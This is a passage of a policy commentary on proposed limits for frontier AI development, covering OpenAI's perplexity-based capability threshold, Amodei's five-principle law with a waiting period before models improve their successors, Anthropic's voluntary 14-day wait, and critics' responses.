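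OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, an idea its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>n</sub>* to the *n* words that actually come next, then

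*perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/n</sup>*

For two words with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is (1/16)<sup>−1/2</sup> = 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

A shared perplexity threshold would leave less room for argument than a phrase such as "many hardened" systems. But companies would have to agree on the test text, keep it out of their training data, and adjust the scores for differences in how their models divide text into pieces. Perplexity is also only loosely connected to particular dangers. Two models could predict text equally well even if one had much more training in carrying out cyberattacks. A company could also make a model more dangerous by giving it better tools, without changing its perplexity.

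OpenAI says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, but it has not proposed where that limit should be. It also has not named anyone to check compliance or suggested a penalty. The proposal therefore offers a way to express a threshold, but somebody would still have to set one.

Amodei argued in September that companies should slow down so that safety work could catch up. His second essay outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under the speed limit, the most specific of these, a company that trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency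 could lengthen it substantially. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he does not think obeying the law should protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait on its own, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. If a model that nobody can control is six generations away, 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible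 and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most advanced AI first.

In September, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit on the pace of development could help the leader stay ahead, which is a reason to let someone else choose the limit, even if the proposal is sincere. Amodei's plan gives an agency some of that power, but Anthropic's voluntary wait applies only to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and for now Anthropic decides which of its models do.
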